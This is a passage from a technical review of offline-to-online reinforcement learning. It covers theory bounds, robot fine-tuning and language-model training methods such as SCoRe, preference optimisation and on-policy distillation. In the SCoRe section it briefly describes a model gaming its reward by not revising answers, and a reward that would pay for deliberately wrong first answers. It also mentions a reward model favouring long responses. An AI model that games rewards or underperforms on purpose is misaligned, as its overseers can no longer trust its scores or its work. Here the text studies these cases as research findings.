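Engineers can also choose which policy to improve. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained 16 policies per dataset with different algorithms and settings, then divided a million online steps among them in rounds of 5,000. After each round, their program fits a straight line to each policy's recent scores to forecast the next few. It subtracts the forecast from the best score so far, divides the difference by the forecast's uncertainty, and selects the policy with the smallest result. If the best score is 60, a policy with a forecast of 50 ± 5 gets 2 and one with a forecast of 40 ± 20 gets 1, so the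 program picks the second policy, which is more likely to beat 60.

On a scale where 100 is the best result that any of the policies could have reached, this method averaged 82.3, compared with 64.3 for training one randomly chosen policy and 63.1 for dividing the steps equally among all 16. Bozkurt and colleagues don't compare it with testing all 16 policies and training the one that scores highest, which they describe as standard practice. Their method also performs poorly when no policy improves for a long time, as with a four-legged robot. With 750,000 steps, the method's average fell to 76.6.

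### Spending 50,000 steps

Suppose an engineer has 600 recordings of a robot arm in a kitchen, with an average score of 0.586 out of 1, and can run the arm for 50,000 more steps. These are the figures for one of the datasets Li and colleagues used. If an episode lasts 250 steps, the engineer can collect 200 new episodes.

| Use | Steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test three pretrained policies, ten episodes each | 7,500 | Evidence for the comparison, judgement for the number of episodes |
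| Collect data and train, in rounds of about 2,000 steps | 37,500 | Evidence from other tasks |
| Test the final policy for 20 episodes | 5,000 | Judgement |

Pretraining requires no new interaction, so the engineer should try several methods. On this dataset, Cal-QL averaged 0.764, cloning 0.222 and ReBRAC 0.133. These differences are large enough to reverse the result of the rule, and someone who tried only ReBRAC would conclude that the data were more useful than the pretrained agent.

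Ten episodes are probably enough to notice this. The recorded scores have a standard deviation of 0.187, and if the policy's scores vary as much, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.059. Cal-QL's advantage over the data is 0.178, three times that standard error. The engineer should keep the test episodes for training, where they also serve as a warm-up. The method of Bozkurt and colleagues needs too many steps here, since a single round for each of 16 candidates would take 80,000.

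The next decision is how to train the Cal-QL policy. The rule recommends protecting the policy, and Li and colleagues also report results after 50,000 steps. The table gives averages over all the cases where the policy was better than the data. Gains and drops are relative to the policy's starting score:

| Method | Best gain | Worst drop |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, new data only | 0.173 | 0.328 |
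| Half old data, no pessimism | 0.155 | 0.293 |
| Half old data with pessimism | 0.132 | 0.072 |

The methods' gains are too similar to rank, given how much they vary between cases, but their drops differ enough to compare. The third method looks best for a physical arm, where a bad policy can break things. In a simulator, where failure does less harm, the engineer might accept the bigger drop. Results in *ROAD* also favour keeping the old data. On the same kitchen dataset, agents with no old data in their batches scored 4.2 out of 100, compared with 38.2 when old data made up 10% of each batch and 41.9 when it made up 50%. Scores in between were erratic, with 39.6 at 20% but only 18.7 at 40%, so the even split is based more on convention than on these results. Learning the share instead would give each of five candidate shares about 30 of the 150 training episodes, which may be too few to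 tell them apart.

During collection, the arm should follow its current policy with a little noise. McInroe and colleagues' results support this at the same budget, but on locomotion tasks with much poorer recordings. PTGOOD might do better if the engineer already has a good world model, though the budget leaves no steps for tuning it. Frequent small rounds of collection are safer than a few large ones, since Chen and colleagues' agents were unstable when new data arrived rarely.

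If ReBRAC's policy were the only one available, 50,000 steps would probably not fix it. When the data were better than the policy, no method recovered to the level of the data in that many steps, on average. Restarting with a fresh network gave the best results after 500,000 steps but not after 50,000. The engineer would do better to spend the time on offline training before using the arm.

The engineer uses the final test to choose between deploying the new policy and the pretrained one, and 20 episodes are barely enough for that. Comparing them with the ten earlier episodes gives a standard error of about 0.072, so a typical gain of 0.132 would be less than two standard errors. An engineer who needs more certainty has to test with episodes that would otherwise be used for training.

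## What theory says about the amount of interaction needed

The plan for spending 50,000 steps was based on experiments with a few simulated tasks, and their results may not carry over to another robot. A theorem holds for every problem that meets its assumptions, but most theorems about how much data is needed give the amount for the hardest such problem and leave out constant factors. They are more useful for learning what the amount depends on than for predicting it.

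### Imitation and compounding errors

Imitation is the simplest case, because behaviour cloning has no value estimates to go wrong. Suppose an episode lasts H steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a clone disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that the expert visits. Ross and colleagues give the bound

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + H²·ε

With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100, the maximum for an episode. One mistake in 100 steps is enough to reach this maximum if it comes at the start and the clone never recovers. If the clone instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and still never recovers, its average cost is about 37.

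Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The policy now learns what to do in the places its own mistakes lead to. If its error in those places is ε, then

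cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + u·H·ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 1 for u = 1 and at most 5 for u = 5. If a wrong action is irreversible, like going through the door to the stairwell, u can be as high as 100, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

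DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u·H, even with unlimited episodes per round. With only a few episodes per round, the basic version needs on the order of u²H² rounds, which is 10,000 for u = 1 and H = 100. Its error may also be larger than the clone's, since one policy has to match the expert in more kinds of states. DAgger also needs an expert who can label every new state, because an agent acting alone finds out how well its action turned out but not which action would have been right.

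### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can do much better than the H² bound suggests. They train the clone with the log loss, which adds up log(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability that the clone gives to the recorded action. With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, the clone's shortfall in reward is at most

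8·R·ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where R is the highest total reward in an episode. Suppose each of 100 steps can pay up to 1, so that R = 100. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the guaranteed shortfall down to 1. Doubling the length of the episodes doubles that number, whereas under the older analysis it would quadruple.

This doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, because an average error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread across episodes. Suppose two clones each disagree with the expert in 1% of steps. One makes a single mistake in every 100-step episode and can lose up to 100 per episode. The other is wrong throughout 1% of episodes and flawless in the rest, so it loses at most 1 per episode on average. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. That chance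 is 100% for the first clone and 1% for the second.

The result holds only if the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, the expert's policy is among the candidates, and the steps share parameters, as they do when one network acts throughout the episode. With a separate policy for every step, ln N grows with H and the quadratic penalty returns. The penalty also returns, in the worst case, when the expert acts partly at random.

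Foster and colleagues also prove that no online method beats cloning in general under the conditions that favour cloning. In a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every learner has a shortfall of at least order H/n for some choice of rewards and expert, even if the learner can query the expert while acting. In their experiments with a simulated walker, cloned policies came equally close to the expert's performance regardless of episode length.

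Interaction may still be useful in practice, because a real network may be unable to represent the expert's policy exactly, and more demonstrations would then leave some error in place. But a long horizon alone does not make interaction necessary for imitation.

### Coverage as a number

Learning from rewards depends heavily on coverage, so theorists need a way to measure it. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, use the coefficient

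C* = the largest value of d_best(s,a) / d_data(s,a)

where d_best(s,a) is the probability that the best policy is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and d_data(s,a) is the same probability for the policy that made the recordings. The maximum runs over all steps, states and actions.

Take a building with two rooms. The right action in room 1 leads to room 2, the right action in room 2 leads to the exit, and a wrong action ends the run. The best policy always acts correctly. The recorded operator chose the right action half the time in room 1 and a fifth of the time in room 2. The two ratios are

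- room 1: 1 / 0.5 = 2
- room 2: 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10

so C* = 10. If the operator had never found the right action in room 2, C* would be infinite. A perfect operator would give C* = 1, even if the building had many other rooms that the recordings never showed, because only the best policy's route counts. The operator's probabilities multiply along that route, so C* can grow very quickly in long tasks.

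### A guarantee for repairing a world model

The closest formal counterpart of the repair claim is more than a decade older than Chen and colleagues' experiments. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of training a world model. In the batch method, a program collects data from a fixed exploratory source, such as an expert's runs, fits a model to them and plans a policy in the model. The policy's shortfall relative to some good policy is at most

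planning error + ½·(c_learned + c_good)·M·(model error on the training data)

Here c_good is a coverage coefficient like C* for the good policy, and c_learned is the same coefficient for the policy that comes out of training. M converts prediction errors into lost reward. Nobody can know c_learned in advance. If the trained robot goes through a door that the recordings never show, which model exploitation makes likely, c_learned is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

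Ross and Bagnell's alternative extends DAgger to world models:

1. Collect half of the new data from the exploratory source and half by running the current policy in the real system.
2. Refit the model to all the data so far.
3. Plan a new policy in the model, and repeat.

For the best policy found along the way, the bound becomes

planning error + c_good·M·(average model error on the combined data)

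The term c_learned disappears because each policy's own runs make up half of the data in its round. If a policy exploits a wrong prediction, the data from its runs raise the model's training error, which provides corrective feedback. The guarantee fails if no available model can fit the combined data, but the training error is then visibly high, whereas a batch model can fit its data well and still produce a very poor policy.

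Even with interaction, the agent still needs a source of data that covers good behaviour, because the factor c_good stays in the bound. The models must also be very accurate. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, M is 9,900. If c_good is 5, a model error of only 0.001 allows a shortfall of about 50, half of the highest possible total cost.

Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter, with equal amounts of data. The alternating method learned to hover with all three exploratory sources they tried. The batch method did well with only one source in each of two hovering tests. An older method, which used the expert's data in the first round and its own policy's data after that, improved at first, then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attributed this to a lack of expert data in later rounds.

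So the theorem supports premise 4 of the argument for interaction about the kind of data needed, but not the claim that a modest amount is enough. In the theorem's setting, half of all the data come from the agent's own policies, whereas in Chen and colleagues' 10% schedule, the agent's own data made up less than 5% of an average batch.

### What fixed data cannot do

In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) ask how many episodes a learner needs if someone has to choose the recorded policy before learning anything about the environment. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a target accuracy of ε, the answer is at least on the order of

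A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

Their hard case resembles a combination lock. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the others lead nowhere useful, and the reward comes only at the end. Without any knowledge of the combination, the best policy for collecting data is to act at random. A learner that sees the results as it goes can keep the part of the combination it has already found and search only for the next action. If every wrong action visibly ends the run, the comparison is:

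| Actions per step | Steps | Random runs per complete success, on average | Most failed runs with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | about 1 million | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | about 1 million | 30 |

Xiao and colleagues prove that an agent can need exponentially many episodes to get within ε of the best possible return, even if it starts from a recorded policy known to be within 2ε.

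But the theorem covers only recordings from a policy that never adapts, so it does not apply to the complete Atari training runs that worked so well for offline agents, which came from an agent that was adapting. The bound is also mild if the number of states or the length of the episodes is small. And if a simulator can start from any state, the number of samples no longer grows exponentially, because the difficulty lies in reaching the distant states.

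Another lower bound applies even when the data are spread as well as possible. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that d known features describe every state and action, that the value function of every policy is a weighted sum of those features, and that the dataset covers all directions in feature space equally. For a one-step problem, ordinary regression would then find the weights from a moderate number of samples. Over H steps, estimating a given policy's value can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, which is about ten million for ten features and ten steps.

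Errors can grow each time the learner passes an estimate back one step. If each step doubles the error, ten steps multiply it by 1,024, and the learner needs far more data to make the original error small enough. Even when the data covers the features well, the policy can reach states that combine them in ways that magnify an error. Wang and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this. The data can come from a policy close to the one being evaluated, or the features can meet a stronger condition, such as being able to represent both the final values and every target that training produces.

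### What old and new data achieve together

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, analyse a simple way to combine the two kinds of data. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, acts on its current value estimates, adds the results to the old data and refits the estimates to everything. It never explores deliberately. Suppose the old data cover a good policy with coefficient C, which here measures how far errors on the old data can understate errors along that policy's route. Then the total number of samples, old and new, is on the order of

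C²·V²·H³·d·ln|F| / ε²

where V is the highest total reward, |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and d, the "bilinear rank", measures roughly how many independent ways the estimates have of being wrong.

The proof addresses the worry that a robot in a building with a thousand unrecorded doors might fall at each one. In each round, if the estimates are accurate both on the old data and where the current policy goes, the policy is about as good as any that the old data cover. Otherwise, the policy is heading somewhere its estimates are wrong, and its next run supplies evidence about that place. This can't happen indefinitely, because each such run rules out some of the d independent ways the estimates can be wrong. The robot therefore needs few falls if the doors share a few features, but many if every door is unlike the others, because d is then large.

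Song and colleagues illustrate the benefit of new interaction with a three-state example. From A, going left leads to B, where both actions give a reward of 1. Going right leads to C, where only one action gives a reward of 1, and the dataset has no examples from C. Two value functions fit the data equally well but disagree about which action is right in C. Both rate left and right equally at A, because an agent that knew the right action in C would also get a reward of 1 there. An agent trained only on the dataset may therefore go right and then choose the wrong action in C. The agent needs only one visit to C to learn which action is right. A pessimistic agent would avoid C without ever visiting it, but in larger problems the known guarantees for offline learning need extra assumptions.

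The guarantee holds only if the agent has about as much old data as new and keeps training on the old data. Song and colleagues also tested Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, starting from 100,000 recorded transitions. It learned nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for that game, while CQL failed completely.

Xie and colleagues reach a less encouraging result, because they count the cost differently. Their learner has no recordings. It has a reference policy with coefficient C*, and it can run that policy or any other, but every episode counts. Running only the reference policy and then learning offline takes on the order of H³·S·C*/ε² episodes, for a small enough ε. Ignoring the reference policy and exploring from scratch takes H³·S·A/ε². They prove that, for C* of at least 2, no method can do better in the worst case than

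H³·S·min(C*, A) / ε²

so mixing the two strategies can't beat the better one by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With ten actions, a reference policy with C* = 3 reduces the number of episodes by about 70%, while one with C* = 50 is best ignored. In the hard case behind the proof, the reference policy reveals that the best action in each state is one of three. The learner still has to try all three, and a cleverer mixture provides no shortcut.

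Mixing does help when the reference policy is good for only part of the task. If it covers the first h steps with coefficient C, but may be useless afterwards, Xie and colleagues' combined method needs on the order of

[ H²·h·S·C + (H − h)³·S·A·C² ] / ε²

episodes. For H = 100, h = 90, C = 2 and A = 10, this comes to about 18% of the figure for exploring from scratch, if the omitted factors are similar. Offline learning alone could need exponentially many episodes, because nothing in the reference policy helps with the last ten steps.

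### The least that a given dataset requires

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how few new episodes a learner needs when it already has a fixed dataset. They consider linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The learner must collect new data until its uncertainty about each policy is small compared with how far that policy falls short of the best. Ruling out a policy therefore takes more data the closer its performance is to the best policy's. Their algorithm needs the minimum number of new episodes, up to factors of the horizon and some smaller terms.

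In a one-step problem, the condition roughly means that each action needs β/g² trials in total. Here g is the action's distance from the best or the target accuracy, whichever is larger, and β depends on the size of the problem and the confidence required. With β = 10 and a target accuracy of 0.1:

| Action | Distance from the best | Trials needed | In the old data | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
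| A | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

C should get all 700 new trials. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano also prove that combining old and new data can work better than using either alone. This doesn't conflict with Xie and colleagues' result, because Wagenmaker and Pacchiano count only the new data.

Their guarantee includes the learner's ability to verify that its policy is close to the best. The robot in the two-building example can behave well by always going east, but it cannot verify that this is best without trying the door. Some of the interaction is therefore needed only for verification, and an engineer who doesn't require verification may need less new data.

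### One fixed round of collection

Most of these methods change their policy after every round, which a hospital or a company may not permit. *Non-adaptive Online Finetuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that chooses one policy for collecting data, runs it for a fixed number of samples and then has to stop. The learner aims to improve on an existing policy as much as possible.

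Huang and colleagues found that the guaranteed improvement is about zero whenever the old data don't rule out that the existing policy is already the best. Suppose a hospital's current treatment works in 50% to 70% of cases, and a new one in 20% to 90%. If the true figure for the new treatment is 20%, no trial can lead to an improvement. The worst case is therefore the same for every trial and can't help the hospital choose between them. They suggest leaving out cases where the existing policy is already the best when planning the trial, which gives up some certainty for a chance of a larger gain.

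The final decision can stay cautious. In their example of a safe rule, the hospital switches only if the lowest plausible success rate of the new treatment is above the highest plausible rate of the old one. With two treatments and 95% confidence, a success rate measured on n patients is accurate to within about √(2.19/n). If the new treatment succeeds in 90% of cases in the trial, 55 patients are enough to justify the switch. If it succeeds in 80%, the hospital needs 220 patients.

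### Recordings from a different environment

Old data may also come from a somewhat different environment, such as last year's warehouse or a simulator. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) analyses this case for environments whose transition probabilities are weighted sums of known components. Its algorithm estimates the weights twice, once from new data alone and once from old and new data together, and uses whichever estimate is more reliable. The algorithm's total loss over K online episodes is never of a higher order than that of learning from scratch, which grows with √K. This loss is lower if the old data are plentiful, well spread and from a similar enough environment.

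As coverage gets worse, the algorithm can tolerate proportionally less difference between the environments. The number of episodes matters as well, because more recordings of the wrong environment don't remove the bias. In a simplified case, suppose that relying on old data adds a loss of 0.02 per episode, while learning from scratch leads to a total loss of √K over K episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the total loss is 20 with the old data and about 32 from scratch. Over 10,000 episodes, the figures are 200 and 100, so whether the same recordings are worth using can depend on the length of the project.

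Zhang and Sinclair prove a nearly matching lower bound for well-spread data, so no algorithm could do much better in that case. However, their method needs a known limit on how much the environments differ, which an engineer may have to guess.

### Why no theorem gives a percentage

These results all concern a number of samples, which can be almost any percentage of the old dataset's size. In the example with three actions, the 700 new trials are 52% of the 1,340 old ones. Another 10,000 recordings of A would reduce this to 6%, but the learner would still need 700 new trials. A stricter accuracy target of 0.05 instead of 0.1 would raise the percentage. A would need 4,000 trials, so with the original dataset the learner would need 3,700 new ones, or 276%.

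The amount of interaction needed also depends on the horizon and the set of candidate functions. In Xie and colleagues' bound, doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the number of episodes needed by eight. Song and colleagues' bound grows with d, which nobody knows how to calculate for a large neural network playing Atari. Most of the guarantees also assume that the network can represent the correct values. They therefore neither support nor refute the finding that 10% was usually enough on Chen and colleagues' tasks.

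Ross and Bagnell's theorem comes closest to recommending a share, and its even split is mainly a safe default. The argument behind it works for other splits. If the agent's own data make up a share p of each round, the factor c_good in the bound becomes half of 1/p or half of c_good/(1 − p), whichever is larger. The two are equal at p = 1/(1 + c_good), and that gives the lowest bound for a given model error:

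| c_good | Best share of own data | Factor at that share | Factor at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 5 | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 50 | 99 |

When the exploratory data cover good behaviour less well, the mix needs more of them and a smaller share of the agent's own data. The best share of the agent's own data is 10% only when c_good is 9, and an engineer can't calculate c_good without already knowing what good behaviour looks like.

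## Evidence from robots and language models

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights and learned a single task. Developers of large robot policies and language models first train a network on a large amount of human behaviour, then adapt it to particular tasks. Such broad data leaves fewer gaps, and the network is already fairly competent before it acts. It might therefore need little data from its own actions, although it can still make mistakes that nobody in its training data made.

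### Robots that retrain between deployments

A robot can't easily retrain while it is moving, so *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2026) studied retraining between batches of attempts. A fixed policy makes a batch of attempts, a new policy is trained on all the data collected so far, and the new policy makes the next batch. In simulation, the starting policies had learned from at most 100 demonstrations per task and succeeded 30% to 65% of the time. Each policy then went through 10 to 20 rounds of 200 attempts at one of six tasks, such as stacking blocks or turning a pen.

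The gains depended on how training used the attempts. Copying all of them worked worst, and copying just the successes helped only at first. The best method also trained a value function on both successes and failures. At each step the policy proposed 64 actions, and the robot took the one with the highest estimated value. This is a mild form of pessimism, because the robot chooses only among actions that its policy is likely to produce. Copying recorded actions with more weight on the valuable ones did not improve the policy on any task. Park and colleagues had already found this method weak in purely offline training.

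Each method collected its own data, so the best method may have benefited from better data as well as better learning. Dong and colleagues found that successful runs were more varied when a value function guided the robot.

They then tested the method on a real arm that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook. After five demonstrations and three rounds of 30 attempts, the success rate had risen by 30% (probably percentage points). Copying successful attempts brought no improvement. The worst-performing method left the original policy unchanged and used a value function, trained on 90 attempts, to choose among its proposed actions. Attarian and colleagues had good results with a similar method, but their frozen policy was large and pretrained. A policy trained on five demonstrations may propose too few good actions to choose from.

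The company Physical Intelligence has tested a similar cycle on a much larger policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs arm movements. It had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how it improves at a particular task:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
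2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Each recorded action gets the label "positive" if it improved the robot's prospects enough, and otherwise "negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, with their labels as an extra input. In use, that input is set to "positive".

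The value network trains on actual outcomes, so it doesn't bootstrap, and the policy never searches untried actions for the one with the highest value. That search made the tandem agents fail even when they trained on actual returns.

| Task | New attempts | Human corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang tape on a hook | 3 rounds of 30 | None | Success rate up by 30% |
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 2 rounds of 300 | None | 50% more successes per hour |
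| Assemble cardboard boxes | 2 rounds of 960 | In 360 attempts per round | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Fold one shirt, collar up | 2 rounds of 600 | None | 97% success |

The last three rows come from Amin and colleagues, who compared the robot with a version of the same policy that learned the task only from demonstrations. In the final task, they laid the shirt out in a way that often made the demonstration-only policy fold it with the collar facing down. The robot learned to avoid this mistake from its own failures, which is a nearly pure case of corrective feedback.

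In both shirt tasks, the robot's own attempts and the success labels were enough without corrections. In box assembly, nobody tested the effect of corrections separately from that of the robot's own attempts. Amin and colleagues think corrections mostly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find on its own, but do little for speed. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round of 960 attempts and doubled only after the second.

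Data alone did not produce these gains either. Training the T-shirt policy on the same attempts with two standard methods hardly improved it over the version trained only on demonstrations. One of these methods was the weighted copying that had failed for Dong and colleagues.

Based on the time limit for each attempt, the T-shirt data total at most 33 hours and the box data at most 320. Each is at most a few percent of the pretraining data, but the pretraining data cover many other tasks. Fixing the collar alone took 1,200 attempts, or up to 67 hours. People also had to label the outcomes and reset the scene. Neither group compared the robot's attempts with an equal number of new demonstrations, so part of the gain may come from having more data about the task.

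### When the state is a text

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Training on text that people or other models wrote is behaviour cloning, so it is offline. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that errors compound as they do in a robot trained by cloning, because a model that makes an early mistake has to continue from text unlike any in its training data. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) traces the idea of this mismatch to Ross and colleagues' work on imitation.

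Generating text is easier than navigating a maze in one respect, because the model doesn't have to learn how its actions change the state. Each action adds a token to the existing text, so only the quality of the result is uncertain.

### Practising on outdated mistakes

An early study tested the difference between recorded and fresh mistakes by trying to teach language models to revise their answers. Revision is a different ability from corrective feedback, but training for it has the same problem. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of maths problems at the first attempt. When they asked it to find and correct a mistake, without telling it whether there was one, its accuracy fell to 41.4%.

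Researchers collected wrong answers from the model, paired each with a right answer to the same problem, and fine-tuned the model to turn the wrong answer into the right one. After fine-tuning, its accuracy rose slightly between the first and second attempts, from 52.4% to 54.2%. During training, the model became better at correcting the original model's wrong answers, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own. The recorded mistakes came from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed which mistakes it made.

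The contrast is clearest in programming, where they fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro. The first column of figures shows how often each version repaired faulty programs that another model had written. The other two show its accuracy on problems it attempted itself:

| Version | Recorded faults repaired | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuned on recorded corrections | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
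| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

Fine-tuning on recorded corrections worked almost as well as SCoRe on recorded faults, yet it made the model's revisions of its own programs harmful.

SCoRe is their reinforcement learning method, and it trains the model on its own attempts. Fresh attempts were not enough by themselves. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it alone, which earns as much on the training problems as real revision. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

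r₁ + r₂ + α·(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3, two right answers score 2, and a right answer followed by a wrong one scores −1. A model could therefore score higher by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. This doesn't seem to have happened in maths, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

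After SCoRe training, the maths model's accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from the first attempt to the second, whereas the original model's fell by 11.2. Most of that 15.6-point difference came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems with the original model and 1.4% with the trained one. The share of problems where revision fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In programming, by contrast, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

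### Preference training with and without fresh text

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. An offline method trains directly on the recorded pairs. An online method first uses them to train a preference model. Then, throughout the language model's training, the language model writes new pairs and the preference model labels the better response in each.

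Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the first controlled comparison of the two methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the same loss function for both. A large preference model stood in for human judges, labelling the original pairs and scoring the final policies. The online method used a separate, smaller preference model trained on the same pairs as the offline method, so online training received no extra information about the large model's preferences.

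Online training still reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, although the difference was small on two. It also generally won more comparisons at the same distance from the starting model.

Tang and colleagues then ran their own version of the tandem experiment. They saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline learner on them from the same starting weights. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small hardware errors. Training on them in random order mostly worked little better than training on the ordinary offline data. Ostrovski and colleagues had instead kept the order and changed the initial weights. Both changes break the match between the data and the current policy. A little shuffling did no harm, so the data need to be only roughly up to date.

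Offline training on pairs of responses from the final online policy barely improved the starting model, even though that policy produced the best responses. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, probably because they were close to what the learner would produce at first.

On a dataset of chatbot conversations, however, the shuffled data came much closer to online training. When Tang and colleagues replaced the loss with one that copies the winning response, the shuffled data matched online training. With larger policies, the gap also narrowed on two of three datasets. The record of a complete online run can therefore be enough for an offline learner, as it was for agents trained on complete Atari runs.

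The online method never updates its preference model. The model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original pairs, and the policy's true performance eventually declined too. A policy trained in a frozen world model runs the same risk. Fresh text shows how the preference model rates the policy's latest responses, but not whether those ratings are wrong.

### How often the data need refreshing

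A compromise between offline and online training is to have the model write new training data at intervals. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this interval for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. They used DPO, which makes the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. A program compared maths answers with known solutions, and a fixed reward model scored responses to general instructions.

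| New data | Maths problems solved | Comparisons won on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never refreshed | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Not reported |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |

In maths, the differences between refresh intervals were within the margin of error. Refreshing the data every 100 steps worked as well as fully online training, and it let the computers generate responses for many steps in parallel. On instruction-following tasks, training at that interval was too unstable. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* reported much worse results when a model refreshed its data every 50 steps, so an interval that is safe in one setting may be too long in another.

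The data in the "never refreshed" row also came from the model itself, but were all generated before training began. Training on these fixed data achieved 56% of the gain from online training in maths, but only 24% in instruction following. So how much a model needs new data depends on the task, even when all the data are its own.

The fixed reward model also tended to favour long responses, so responses grew longer during training. The share of maths problems solved fell from 47.4% to 35.0% for the model that trained online on instructions alone. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on both instructions and maths, it solved 57.3% of the maths problems and won 65.6% of the comparisons on instructions.

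### A teacher that marks the student's own text

On-policy distillation replaces the reward model with a teacher, usually a stronger language model. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates the probability that it would have given to each token. In the most common version, the loss for a token is

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

In on-policy distillation, if the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the loss is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The teacher plays a role similar to the expert's in DAgger. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, note that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use this method. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) extends it to an earlier stage of training, where the student continues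 passages from ordinary training text and a teacher evaluates the continuations.

Training a student on its own text can also make it worse. Li and colleagues took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it using its earlier version as the teacher. The model lost almost everything it had gained. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family had the same effect, although it scored slightly higher than the student on the benchmarks. In other tests, a larger teacher from the same training process helped little, while one that had gained new abilities from further reinforcement learning helped much more.

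Some failing runs recovered when the student first trained offline on a fixed set of the teacher's text. This made the two models' likely next tokens more similar, so the teacher's feedback on text the student generated became more useful.

The teacher's marks become less reliable later in a long response, presumably because the student's text has by then drifted from what the teacher would write. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* notes that token-level versions of the method compare the student and teacher separately at each position, so they ignore how an early choice affects later ones.

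### Agents that see what their actions do

A frozen teacher or reward model contributes only what it has already learned, whereas an environment can return information that was in no model's training data, such as the error message a website shows when an agent enters an invalid date.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained language agents on such outcomes without any rewards. For each state in a set of expert demonstrations, the agent proposed several other actions, and the program carried them out and recorded what happened. One method trained the agent to predict these results before it imitated the expert. A second had it write an explanation, based on the results, of why the expert's action was better, and then trained it on the explanation and the action together. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

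| Environment | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
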